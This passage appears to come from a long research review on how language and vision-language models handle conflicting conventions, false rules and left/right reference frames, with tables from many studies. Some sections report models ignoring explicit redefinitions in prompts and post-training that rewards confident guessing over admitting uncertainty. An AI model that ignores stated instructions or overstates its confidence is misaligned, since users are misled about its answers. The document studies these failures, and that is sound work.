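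Chen and colleagues also checked whether the disagreement itself caused the effect. They spelled out the answers in both halves of the data, which makes the task harder without creating a conflict, and separately mixed algebra with physics, which makes the data more varied. Neither change produced a clear effect. The physics control used only one pair of subjects, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

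#### Does the share match the data?

Chen tested the central prediction of the mixture model by changing the proportions:

| Training data | Predicted share in words | Measured share in words | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, equal parts | 50% | 45% | 37% |
| Shuffled, two parts numerals to one part words | 33% | 31% | 38% |
| Numerals first, then words, equal parts | no prediction | 73% | 38% |
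| Numerals first, then words, two parts to one | no prediction | 70% | 38% |

The predictions for shuffled data are good, though both measured shares are a little lower than predicted, probably because Qwen2.5 already tended to write numerals before fine-tuning. A model's convention weights therefore reflect all of its training data, and a small fine-tuning set doesn't completely replace them.

A model that matches the proportions overall could still answer some problems consistently in one form and the rest consistently in the other, rather than hedging on each problem. To check, Chen drew four answers per problem from models trained on a harsher version of the conflict, in which half of the training answers were too high by one. Models that had committed to one convention gave all four answers correctly in the same convention on 26–30% of problems. Models trained on shuffled data did so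 on only 7–9%, and gave a mixture of forms on most problems. Both groups left about the same number of problems unsolved. So the models trained on shuffled data do hedge on individual problems, and repeated sampling can reveal it.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports a similar pattern with ordinary facts. The researchers fine-tuned four models on pairs of conflicting answers, then tested 1,000 conflicts in five wordings each. GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and Qwen3 4B gave each 0.37. An answer with no conflicting alternative got between 0.60 and 0.66.

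#### Where the mixture model falls short

Chen's results also show that a model's choice of convention is related to its skill. On the harsher version, a model used the shifted answer about 45% of the time on problems it solved on all four tries, and about 35% of the time on problems it solved on only some tries, otherwise giving the true answer. The model relied more on what it had learned in pretraining when a problem was hard. If vision-language models behave the same way, they will use the viewer's frame most often on pictures where the geometry is difficult.

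Recent data can also have more influence than their proportion suggests. Fine-tuning usually lowers the learning rate, the size of each update, toward zero by the end. Chen found that, under this schedule, alternating between blocks of the two conventions gave nearly the same result as shuffling if each block was at most a quarter of a pass through the data. With a constant learning rate, the share of the convention that came last ranged from 36% for shuffled data to 82% for alternation between complete halves. Finishing one convention before starting the other gave 85–87% under both schedules.

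This could matter a great deal for assistants, which are post-trained after they have been trained on most of their data. A fairly small set of examples at the end might set the default frame, whichever convention is more common in the captions. Chen's experiments are too small and specialized to show that this happens, but they are a reason not to infer a model's default from the caption counts alone.

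The mixture model also fails when the rarer convention has too few examples for a model to learn it. In one series of tests, models that saw only spelled-out answers got 21% of problems right in that form after training on 720 examples, 5% after 468 and none after 234. Model size also matters. After training on a shuffled, equal mix of the two conventions, a model with 3 billion parameters gave 13% of its answers in words, and one with 14 billion gave 47%. The larger model came closer to the true mixture mainly because the smaller one had barely learned to write its answers as words.

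#### Conflicts in real mathematics data

All of these conflicts were artificial. To see how often such conflicts occur naturally, Chen and colleagues looked for problems shared by two public datasets and compared the reference answers.

| Datasets | Shared problems | Same value, written differently | Different values | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath-CoT and OpenR1 | 92,359 | 9 | 51 | 1,700 |
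| NuminaMath-CoT and GSM8K | 7,169 | 12 | 148 | 2,081 |
| OpenR1 and NuminaMath-TIR | 14,362 | 31 | 70 | 620 |
| NuminaMath-CoT and NuminaMath-TIR | 65,456 | 1,284 | 396 | 11,150 |
| NuminaMath-CoT and its own duplicates | 42,535 | 161 | 3,153 | 5,409 |

Conflicts of convention were rare. They reached 2% only between two datasets from the same curator, one of which has answers computed in Python and gives 0.75 where the other gives ¾. Among the duplicates in NuminaMath-CoT, disagreements about value were about twenty times as common as disagreements about form. But the automatic check left many more pairs undecided than it classified as conflicts of convention, so the true numbers could be considerably higher.

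The count also misses the kind of conflict that the experiment created, where the two halves of the training data followed different conventions throughout but had no problems in common. Similarly, few photographs have one caption in the viewer's frame and another in the woman's, but a model still has to apply one meaning of "left" to the next photograph. A low rate of direct contradiction is therefore only weak evidence that the data follow a single convention.

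The team tried to repeat the experiment with real conflicts, using problems where one dataset has a fraction and the other a decimal. This failed because their scoring program treats ¾ and 0.75 as equal, so the scores could not show which form a model had used. Treating them as equal is reasonable in mathematics, where most people would accept either. A conflict between left and right can't be resolved this way, because a robot that fetches the cup on the wrong side has made a real mistake.

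### When one of the rules is false

Training might favour the better of two readings even when both are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a strong version of this idea, in which one of the two answers is false. He trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one.

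In one set of corpora the errors were random, and in the other they followed a single false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which leaves out the second multiplication. Such a rule is coherent, meaning it gives one definite answer to every problem, and a model can learn to predict that answer.

#### How to measure the preference

Comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one incorrect solution is a misleading way to test whether a model prefers correct solutions. Suppose a model has no preference and reproduces the training frequencies, giving half its probability to the correct solution and half to errors. If the error could take ten equally likely forms, each form gets only 5%, and the correct solution is ten times as probable as any one of them.

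Krestnikov therefore listed every error that his program could have generated for a problem and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(error) over all possible errors).

A model that reproduces the frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take.

| Parameters | Share against random errors | Wins against one random error | Share against a coherent false rule |
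|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution did somewhat better against random errors, but it did not improve against a coherent false rule at any model size. Its share against the false rule was slightly below 50%, mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings tend to get more probability. For solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

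Small models spread probability over many strings that never occurred in training, and the measure counts these as errors. The smaller models' very low shares for random errors therefore don't mean that those models preferred errors. On similar problems with no errors in the training data, where a perfect model would score 100%, the smallest model scored 64% and the 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%.

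Krestnikov withdrew his earlier argument that comparisons with a single error show that models favour whichever set of answers is easier to compress. When he replaced one false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem, the correct solution's win rate against a single error rose from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability stayed at 48%. The win rate rose only because the errors' probability was split between two forms. In a second experiment, he made a false rule more complicated by having it store more constants, and again only the comparison with a single error improved.

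#### Predictable errors in larger models

A further experiment tested why some errors become less likely. Each false answer was now a product with a number added to it. In one condition the added number was random. In another it depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a rule that a model could learn. Krestnikov scored both conditions against the same list of possible errors, using models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

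The correct answer's share was 55–57% when the errors were random and 43–45% when the model could predict them. It was again about 50% when the errors followed a single coherent rule. These values hardly changed with size.

The 43% share probably doesn't show that the models had come to favour the false system. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the false answer given by the rule, the correct one had 64–72% of the probability. The share was low because the models also put probability on other wrong answers, perhaps only because they were less sure of their arithmetic. It is safer to conclude that models favour errors less when they can't predict them.

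The one exception was a rule that added the same constant to the first multiplication in each problem. It did worse than the correct rule at every model size, and the correct answer got 56% at 86 million parameters and 63% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it isn't certain that every coherent rule can do as well as the correct one.

#### How far this applies to left and right

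A coherent false rule affects the loss much as a second convention does, because it gives a definite answer to every question and nothing in the question shows which of the two rules applies. The mixture model predicts a 50–50 split in that situation, which is close to what Krestnikov found.

As expected, the false answer was also favored more often when more of the training solutions followed the false rule. When 60% of them did, the false answer was the more probable one in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, in 90%. Always choosing the more probable of the two answers would therefore have made the majority rule look more dominant than it was in the data.

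The analogy fails in one important way, because a false rule contradicts the rest of mathematics. A model could find the mistake by checking its work, for instance by putting numbers into the equation. No such check can show that the viewer's left is wrong, because it is a correct description. If training doesn't reliably remove a false rule, there is even less reason to expect it to remove a convention that is correct but unintended.

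Unlike the two rules, the conventions can also be translated into each other. Someone who knows which way the woman is facing can convert "on the viewer's left" into her own left or right. A model that learned to do this could use the many captions in the viewer's frame to get better at the woman's frame too, so a rare convention might need fewer examples than these experiments suggest.

### When a rule has too little support

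A model can learn what a cue means and later stop using it, contrary to what the discussion of cues assumed. Li and Sreedhar (2026) show this in *Natural Ungrokking*. They trained language models with 11.5 million parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on the rule that the pronoun after a girl's name should be "she". For example, after "Sue cried because", "she" should be more probable than "he".

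The name is a cue to the pronoun, but "he" is more common in the text overall. "Sue cried because" is therefore a conflict item, since the name suggests "she" and the overall frequency suggests "he". In "Tom cried because", both suggest "he".

One model trained on ordinary web text answered 94% of the conflict items correctly after 925 training steps. By step 3,500 it was getting almost none of them right, although the training data had not changed and the model still handled names like Tom perfectly. The drop was not visible in the overall loss. The rule survived in none of the runs on web text but in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories in which girls' names and "she" occur together much more often.

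The two collections differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the amount of support was responsible. Li and Sreedhar therefore ran a more controlled experiment within TinyStories, using the rule that "an" comes before a vowel sound. They changed some proportion of the "an"s to "a" and left everything else alone.

| Share of the evidence that favours "an" | Final accuracy on the rule |
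|---|---|
| 96% (original text) | 96% |
| 48% | 67% |
| 32% | 49% |
| 24% | 29% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 0% | 0% |

Accuracy fell steadily as the evidence for the rule decreased, while other grammatical skills stayed within five points of their original level. This is strong evidence that the balance between two competing patterns determines how well a model retains a rule, but it doesn't give a formula for the point at which the model loses it. The researchers' theory ranked rules by their ratio of support to competition, and both of its ranking predictions failed, partly because their counting method missed many relevant examples in the web text.

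When the researchers added sentences with girls' names and "she" to the web text, at up to three times the density in TinyStories, no model recovered the pronoun rule in a way that passed their checks. Concentrating the extra sentences before the point of collapse didn't help either. The added sentences used different names from the test, so a model had to apply the rule to girls' names in general.

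For captions, this suggests that a phrase such as "from her own left" could appear in the data and still have little lasting effect, if it is rare and the viewer's frame is usually right without it. A model that neglects such a cue may still be able to learn it later. The failure to restore a rule occurred with only one rule in a very small model, whereas the 7-billion-parameter model in *The Free-Recipe Limit* readily learned to follow a written convention during fine-tuning.

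Larger models also seem less prone to the collapse. Li and Sreedhar ran the same test on saved training stages of Pythia, a public family of language models. All the models learned the pronoun rule early. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, lost the most of it by the end of training, while models with 410 million parameters or more showed no collapse. The larger models kept applying the rule correctly when a name was the cue, whereas in the worked example, which has no cue, a more skilled model is less likely to give the answer that a user in the minority wants.

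## Do the errors become more confident as models grow?

Some errors become more confident as models grow, but there is no general rule. In many of the model families tested up to 2023, larger models were more likely to ignore an instruction to use a familiar word or symbol in an unusual way. Still larger models often did better, as did the same models when given a worked example. Results since 2025 are mixed. These experiments used redefined symbols, swapped function names and factual questions, so they test the hypothesis about left and right only by analogy.

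"More confident errors" can mean several things:

| Claim about larger models | What to measure on conflict items |
|---|---|
| They get the less common convention right less often | share of right answers at each model size |
| They give the wrong answer a higher probability | probability of each possible answer |
| They repeat the wrong answer more often | agreement between answers sampled at a fixed temperature |

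A result can support one of these claims without supporting the others. Suppose a model always picks the more probable of two answers. If the probability it assigns to the wrong answer rises from 0.6 to 0.9, it is wrong both times, so its accuracy stays the same. If that probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the model goes from right to wrong with hardly any change in confidence.

### Redefining pi

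The best-known evidence comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 submissions.

One winner, Redefine, gives a familiar symbol or expression a new meaning and then asks a simple question about it. In one item, the prompt redefines pi as 462 and asks for its first digit. The model must choose between 4, which follows the new definition, and 3, which follows the usual one. Crowd workers agreed with the intended answer on every item they checked.

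In every model series, the largest model did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above chance, and more than half of the series ended at or below chance. The task was motivated by the possibility that larger models might become more confident in the usual meanings of symbols. But the published curves show accuracy, which depends only on which answer is more probable, not on how much more probable it is.

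The small models may have done well on Redefine simply because they are easily swayed by their prompts. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly models favour words that have already appeared in the prompt. In the two families they tested, the largest models were four times as resistant to false statements in the prompt as the smallest. "Pi is 462" looks like a false statement, so a larger model that resists misinformation would tend to get Redefine wrong.

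Another winner, Sig Figs, is closer to a conflict of conventions, because both of its answer choices follow ordinary ways to round a number. One item asks for 93786.33378597 to two significant digits. The right answer is 94000, and the alternative, 93786.33, is rounded to two decimal places. All the model series started at chance, and most fell well below it as the models grew. McKenzie and colleagues describe this as a form of goal misgeneralization, since some larger models were consistently good at the wrong kind of rounding.

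The prompts in both tasks contain an explicit cue, and a model that gives the usual answer has failed to follow it. In the example of the photograph of the woman and the cup, someone who asks whether the cup is on the left without saying whose left gives the model no such cue. In the mixture model, Redefine and Sig Figs test whether P(c | x) changes enough when the input names a convention, so they don't show what a model does when the input leaves the convention open.

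The decline on Redefine is also less general than it appeared in the contest. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training. They found no significant effect of size on Redefine or Sig Figs, although the two largest models seemed to get worse at Redefine during training. The effect of size was much clearer on Memo Trap, which asks for a famous quotation with a different last word. Larger models did worse on it, and their accuracy fell faster as training continued.

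### Swapped Python functions

The most direct evidence that the probability of a wrong answer can rise with model size comes from computer code. Python lets programmers reassign the names of its built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `print` returns the length of a list and `len` displays something on the screen.

In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) put a line like this before each of 1,000 functions from public code repositories. They then compared the probabilities that models gave to two versions of the rest of the function. The original ignored the swap, and the corrected version exchanged the two names throughout.

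Every model assigned a higher probability to the original version than to the corrected one, so accuracy was zero at every size. But the loss did change, which is the negative logarithm of the corrected version's probability after rescaling the two probabilities to add up to one. A higher loss means the model assigns a larger share of the probability to the wrong program.

In the OPT and GPT-3 families, which are trained mainly on ordinary text, the loss rose with size, and the correlations between the logarithms of size and loss were 0.94 and 0.97. The trend was weak or absent in two families of CodeGen models, which are trained on code (0.46 and 0.10), and absent in FLAN-T5, a text model with a different architecture (0.01). OpenAI's Codex models seemed to improve with size, but there were only two of them.

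These are relative probabilities of two programs that the researchers supplied, so they don't measure how likely a model is to write either one. Memorization could also contribute, since the training data may have included some of the original functions, and larger models memorize more of their training data.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues couldn't get probabilities from the chat models of the time, so they showed those models both programs and asked which was correct. All of the models did worse than random guessing. Anthropic's models chose the correct program 10–18% of the time, and the larger model did better. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose it less than 4% of the time.

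### Recovery in larger models

Inverse scaling sometimes reverses. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM models on the contest's 11 tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the original contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. It improved steadily on one task and kept getting worse on the other four, including Redefine.

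Their tentative explanation is that each task contains an easier distractor task. For Sig Figs, the distractor is rounding to decimal places. Small models can do neither task and answer roughly at random. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, so they are consistently wrong. The largest models can do the real task and identify it as the one required.

Prompting changed the results too:

| Task and prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
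|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine, no example | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Redefine, one worked example | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Redefine, one example with reasoning | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |
| Sig Figs, no example | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% |
| Sig Figs, one worked example | 41.2% | 37.7% | 34.5% | 74.2% |

A single example raised the largest model's accuracy on Redefine by 25 percentage points. The model could evidently use new definitions more often than it did with the instruction alone, so much of the original failure was in choosing which meaning to use. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the example made accuracy rise with model size, but mostly because the smallest model got worse. Without an example, telling the models to think step by step made accuracy much worse, and the largest scored 17.0%. Wei and colleagues noticed that on tasks where this instruction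 lowered accuracy, the models often produced no reasoning.

These results are good evidence against assuming that a downward trend will continue, but they don't show that the problem is solved. Even with an example, the largest model got about 30% of the Redefine items wrong, compared with about half for guessing. McKenzie and colleagues also found that extra examples made every model they tried them on worse at Sig Figs, the opposite of the effect on the largest PaLM model.

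The 2026 paper *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* reports inverse scaling on 7.7% of ordinary benchmark problems. It attributes the failures to prompts that led the models to overthink, not to a lack of ability, which is another reason to check the prompt before blaming model size.

The distractor explanation suggests that when a question names the woman's frame, small models might perform at chance, medium-sized models might answer in the viewer's frame, and large models might answer in hers. If the question doesn't name a frame, the best a larger model can do is recognize the ambiguity.

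### Redefinition tests since 2025

In *Pitfalls of Scale* (2025), Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues gave 19 models new values for 15 constants, including pi and the speed of light. Some prompts assigned a new number, and others swapped one constant for another, such as pi for Planck's constant. They called an answer anchored if it was right under the original value but wrong under the new one.

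Their results for Meta's Llama 3 models show how much the trend depends on the question. The table gives the number of anchored answers out of 15 when the prompt swapped constants of very different sizes:

| Question and answer format | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit of the constant, free answer | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Simple calculation, free answer | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Several reasoning steps, free answer | 3 | 5 | 8 |
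| Several reasoning steps, multiple choice | 3 | 11 | 14 |

Anchoring rose clearly with size only on the hardest questions. It fell on simple calculations, although with 15 questions per cell, differences of one or two mean little. Larger models can also produce more of the usual answers, which gives them more chances to anchor. Without any redefinition, the three models gave 8, 12 and 11 correct free answers to the hardest questions. Anchored free answers equalled about 38%, 42% and 73% of those totals, so the extra chances don't explain the whole increase.

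Some of the hardest questions are open to interpretation. One redefines pi and then asks for the Earth's surface area. Stringli and colleagues expect a calculation with the new value, but giving a symbol a new meaning doesn't change the size of the Earth. A model that gives the real area could be ignoring the instruction or interpreting it more narrowly. The researchers didn't test people on these questions. The perfect human score they mention comes from the earlier contest, which had easier questions.

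They also conclude that "false confidence" rises with model size, by which they mean that larger models refuse less often. When the Llama models answered freely without examples, refusals made up 56% of the answers that were neither right nor anchored for the smallest model, 39% for the middle one and 1% for the largest. The shares for the three Mistral models were 7%, 18% and 16%, so this pattern doesn't hold in every family. Refusal rates also don't measure how much probability a model gives to a wrong answer.

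Newer models don't necessarily anchor more. On the hardest swap questions, 9 of 15 free answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were anchored, compared with 6 of 15 from the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With multiple choice, the number fell from 11 to 5. Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended reasoning made little further difference.

#### Measuring the pull of the usual meaning

A word's old meaning can influence a model's probabilities even when the model answers correctly. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) gives familiar words temporary definitions. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a related word. The right answer is "forest", while the usual meaning of "doctor" suggests "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to "class", a word with no strong link to hospitals.

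For each prompt, Wang calculated the margin

log P(right answer) − log P(tempting answer),

and then subtracted the margin for the familiar word from the margin for the control. This difference measures interference from the usual meaning. For Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the margin was about 16.8 with "class" and 8.0 with "doctor". The interference was therefore about 8.8, although the model still considered "forest" about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital".

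The average interference was positive in all 11 models, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. It was larger when a model more strongly preferred the tempting answer without a redefinition. But after Wang controlled for word frequency, model family and other differences, larger models and instruction-tuned models showed less interference. This contradicts the idea that larger models generally give more weight to the usual meaning.

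The models covered a narrow range of sizes, from about 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, and all date from 2024 or earlier. The task was also much easier than the hard questions from Stringli and colleagues, because the definition contained the answer. Larger models may get better at looking up a new meaning but still tend to stop using it partway through a long calculation. That would fit both sets of results, but neither study tested it.

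*When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) shows that newer models still have trouble following explicit definitions. It describes errors in formal reasoning that are logically coherent but violate a definition in the prompt. The errors are also stable, so sampling more answers often fails to expose them.

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026), eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered questions about measurements in videos after being told the scale of the scene. For four models, multiplying the stated scale by ten typically multiplied the answer by about five instead of ten. Every model was most accurate at the scene's normal scale.

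### Errors that survive resampling

Repeated sampling can expose uncertainty, because a model that is guessing should give different answers on different tries. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where this fails. They took a model's most probable answer, sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and checked whether all 16 meant the same thing. If all 16 matched and the answer was wrong, the researchers called it a self-consistent error.

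Researchers tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. As the models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models were therefore more accurate overall, and a larger share of their errors were self-consistent.

The self-consistent share of errors can rise without any individual error becoming more confident. Suppose a small model makes 40 errors, 10 of them self-consistent, and a larger model corrects 25 of the others without changing those 10. The self-consistent share rises from 25% to 67% because the easier errors are gone. To show that confidence increased, researchers would have to compare it on the same questions across model sizes.

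The test can also make moderate confidence look like certainty. If a model gives the viewer's answer a probability of 0.8, as in the earlier 80/20 example, each sample at a temperature of 0.5 has about a 94% chance of using the viewer's frame. The chance that all 15 samples do so is about 40%. It rises to about 83% if the underlying probability is 0.9 and falls below 1% if it is 0.6. A fairly small change in the model's probabilities can therefore decide whether an error counts as self-consistent.

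Most of these errors don't seem to come from widely shared conventions. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. If both models had learned the same dominant convention from the web, they should have agreed more often. Gaps in each model's factual knowledge seem a more likely cause. But the comparison used factual questions, so two models could still share a default for left and right.

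Self-consistent errors are hard to detect, whatever their cause. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. On science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.88 at separating inconsistent errors from correct answers, but only 0.46 for self-consistent errors. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Using the model's internal activations worked better, and adding activations from a different model usually helped further, though the second model is less useful if it shares the same convention.

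### Errors that lead to more errors

A confident error early in a long answer can affect the rest of it. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied this by splitting long factual answers into individual claims and checking whether evidence supported each one. He estimated how often claims were false at the start of an answer and how much that rate rose by the end.

The table below gives results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on the LongFact++ benchmark. The last column applies the estimated rise to the starting rate.

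| Parameters | False claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | False claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | about 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | about 57% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | about 49% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | about 42% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | about 34% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | about 28% |

The larger models' answers deteriorated more in relative terms, which is what the paper's title refers to, but their claims were more accurate than the smaller models' at both the start and the end. The relative increase in errors is steep partly because their error rates started much lower. The share of supported claims also generally increased with model size on the other two benchmarks, although the 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 14-billion one on both.

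Chakrabarti also measured whether false claims cluster. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a false claim was 1.08 times as likely after another false claim as after a supported one, and in the 8-billion-parameter model it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model's errors were therefore more clustered, but it made fewer of them, with the rate of false claims after supported ones falling from 74% to 29%.

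When a model began its first false claim, the uncertainty in its next-token probabilities rose sharply, then fell by half within one token. Its disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. In a cluster of false claims, semantic entropy was about 30% lower for later claims than for the first one. So a model can be uncertain when it makes the first false claim and more confident in the ones that follow from it.

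A choice of frame might work in a similar way. A robot that describes a cup as on the woman's left, when it is on her right, could go on to give fluent directions based on that description. After the first sentence sets the frame, there is less reason to hesitate in the next one. This remains a prediction, because Chakrabarti tested factual claims rather than spatial descriptions.

### What post-training rewards

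Confidence depends on training as well as model size. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its data, but post-training often rewards the answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, which have had only pretraining, are often well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, and that post-training with reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

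The 80/20 example shows why this might happen. Suppose a grader gives one point when the answer matches what the user meant and nothing otherwise. If 80% of users mean the viewer's left, a skilled model that gives the viewer's answer with probability q earns an average of

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

The average reward is highest at q = 1, whereas the average pretraining penalty was lowest at q = 0.8. Rewarding correct answers can therefore push a model from 80% confidence to near certainty, even if users mean each frame as often as before. Increasing the model's size alone would not do this if the model stayed close to the best pretraining solution.

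Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. If 70% of users mean the viewer's left, always giving the viewer's answer scores an average of 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points, so it is better to say that the question is ambiguous. If 80% of users mean the viewer's left, the average rises to 0.2 points and answering becomes worthwhile. The rule discourages weak guesses, but it still favours the viewer's frame when one user in five means something else.

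The redefinition experiments give mixed results on whether post-training strengthens the usual reading. McKenzie and colleagues found steeper inverse scaling in some post-trained models on a task that required copying a sentence without correcting its mistakes. In the Python experiment, InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, did worse than the GPT-3 models they came from. But Wang found less interference in instruction-tuned models. Better instruction-following could help a model use a cue, even if the same training makes it overconfident without one.

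Asking a model how sure it is doesn't avoid these problems. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence depends on the rating scale. Across seven models, ratings from 0 to 20 generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings from 0 to 100, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. A study that compares model sizes should therefore use the same scale for every model, and preferably record the probabilities as well.

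### Testing left and right directly

A direct test would give several sizes of one model family questions about left and right whose answer differs between two conventions. Researchers would record the probability of each answer with and without a cue, before and after post-training.

Larger models that kept answering from the viewer's frame despite a cue to use the woman's would resemble the models that ignored the new value of pi. Models that scored near chance even in the viewer's frame, as the OpenCLIP models did, would lack the skill.

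Researchers would also need to know which reference frame users mean when they give no cue. If 80% of them mean the viewer's left, a larger model that assigns the viewer's answer a probability of 0.8 would be better calibrated than a smaller one that assigns it 0.6. The larger model would be overconfident only if it went above 0.8.

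## Which frame do vision-language models use for left, right, front and behind?

Most vision-language models answer in the viewer's frame when a question doesn't specify one, and they take "in front of" to mean the side nearer the viewer, as English speakers usually do. The 2024 models mostly failed to switch when a question specified another frame. Newer models are far better at left and right, but the tests showing this improvement mostly use the viewer's frame.

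Models could have learned to default to the viewer's frame from their data, since most of the left-right captions that Liu and colleagues counted follow it. The default could also come from the architecture. A model receives a picture as a grid with numbered rows and columns, so it can find which of two objects is on the viewer's left by comparing their column numbers. Both explanations predict the same answers for most pictures, so the useful evidence comes from cases where their predictions differ.

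### One object circling another

Lee and colleagues tested nine models with COMFORT, the Consistent Multilingual Frame of Reference Test. Its computer-generated scenes show one object circling another in 36 pictures, moving 10 degrees each time. In the ball scenes, a ball circles another ball. In the car scenes, a basketball circles one of ten objects that have a front, such as a car, a horse or a sofa. That object faces the left or right edge of the picture, and a woman in the scene faces the right edge.

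For every picture, the model answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is the basketball to the left of the horse?" Models tend to say yes too readily, so the researchers look at probabilities as well as answers. They divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", then stretch the results so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. As the ball goes around, these values trace a curve, which the researchers compare with the curve that each frame predicts:

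expected value = (cos θ + 1) / 2

Here θ is the angle between the ball's direction from the horse and exact "left" in a given frame. The expected value is 1 when the two directions match, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 0 when they are opposite.

Suppose the horse faces the left edge of the picture. Its own left is then the side nearer the camera, while the woman's left points away from the camera. If the ball is 60 degrees from the viewer's left, on the side toward the camera, the three frames predict different values:

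| Frame | Angle between the ball and "left" | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer's | 60° | 0.75 |
| Horse's | 30° | 0.93 |
| Woman's | 150° | 0.07 |

One picture isn't enough to tell which frame a model uses, because 0.75 and 0.93 are close. But over the whole circle, the three curves peak in different places. Lee and colleagues calculate the root mean square difference between the model's curve and each predicted curve, and multiply it by 100. The model seems to use the frame with the lowest error. Random answers give an error of about 46.

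The cosine is a convenient assumption about where "left" fades out. Accuracy is based on a simpler 90-degree rule, which makes "yes" correct at 17 of the 36 positions, so a model that always says yes scores 47.2%. GLaMM, one of the nine models, scored exactly that when asked about the camera's viewpoint, and its yes-or-no answers alone would have suggested that it could not locate the ball. Yet its probabilities fitted the viewer's frame well, with an error of 23.3.

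### The default frame

When the question named no viewpoint, six of the nine models clearly fitted the viewer's frame best:

| Model | Error in the viewer's frame | In the object's frame | In the woman's frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 15.8 | 54.3 | 51.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20.8 | 45.7 | 43.1 |
| GLaMM | 21.4 | 49.8 | 44.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 24.0 | 51.1 | 48.9 |
| MiniCPM-V | 26.7 | 51.5 | 51.3 |
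| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 50.9 | 51.3 |

The other three, all from the BLIP family, had no clear preference. They also often misreported which objects were in the picture, so their results are weak evidence of which frame they use.

The ball scenes test how models assign a front to a ball, which has none of its own. The same six models' answers best fit reflection, the usual English pattern, in which the side nearest the viewer is the front and left and right stay as the viewer sees them. GPT-4o's error was 27.4 for reflection, 49.7 for translation and 55.5 for rotation.

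These averages hide a large difference between directions. GPT-4o's accuracy in the viewer's frame, with a question that began "From the camera's viewpoint", was 89.2% on the ball scenes and 78.3% on the car scenes. Almost all of the drop came from front and behind:

| Relation | Ball scenes | Car scenes |
|---|---|---|
| To the left of | 94.4% | 91.7% |
| To the right of | 94.4% | about 94% |
| Behind | 87.8% | 69.0% |
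| In front of | 80.0% | 58.6% |

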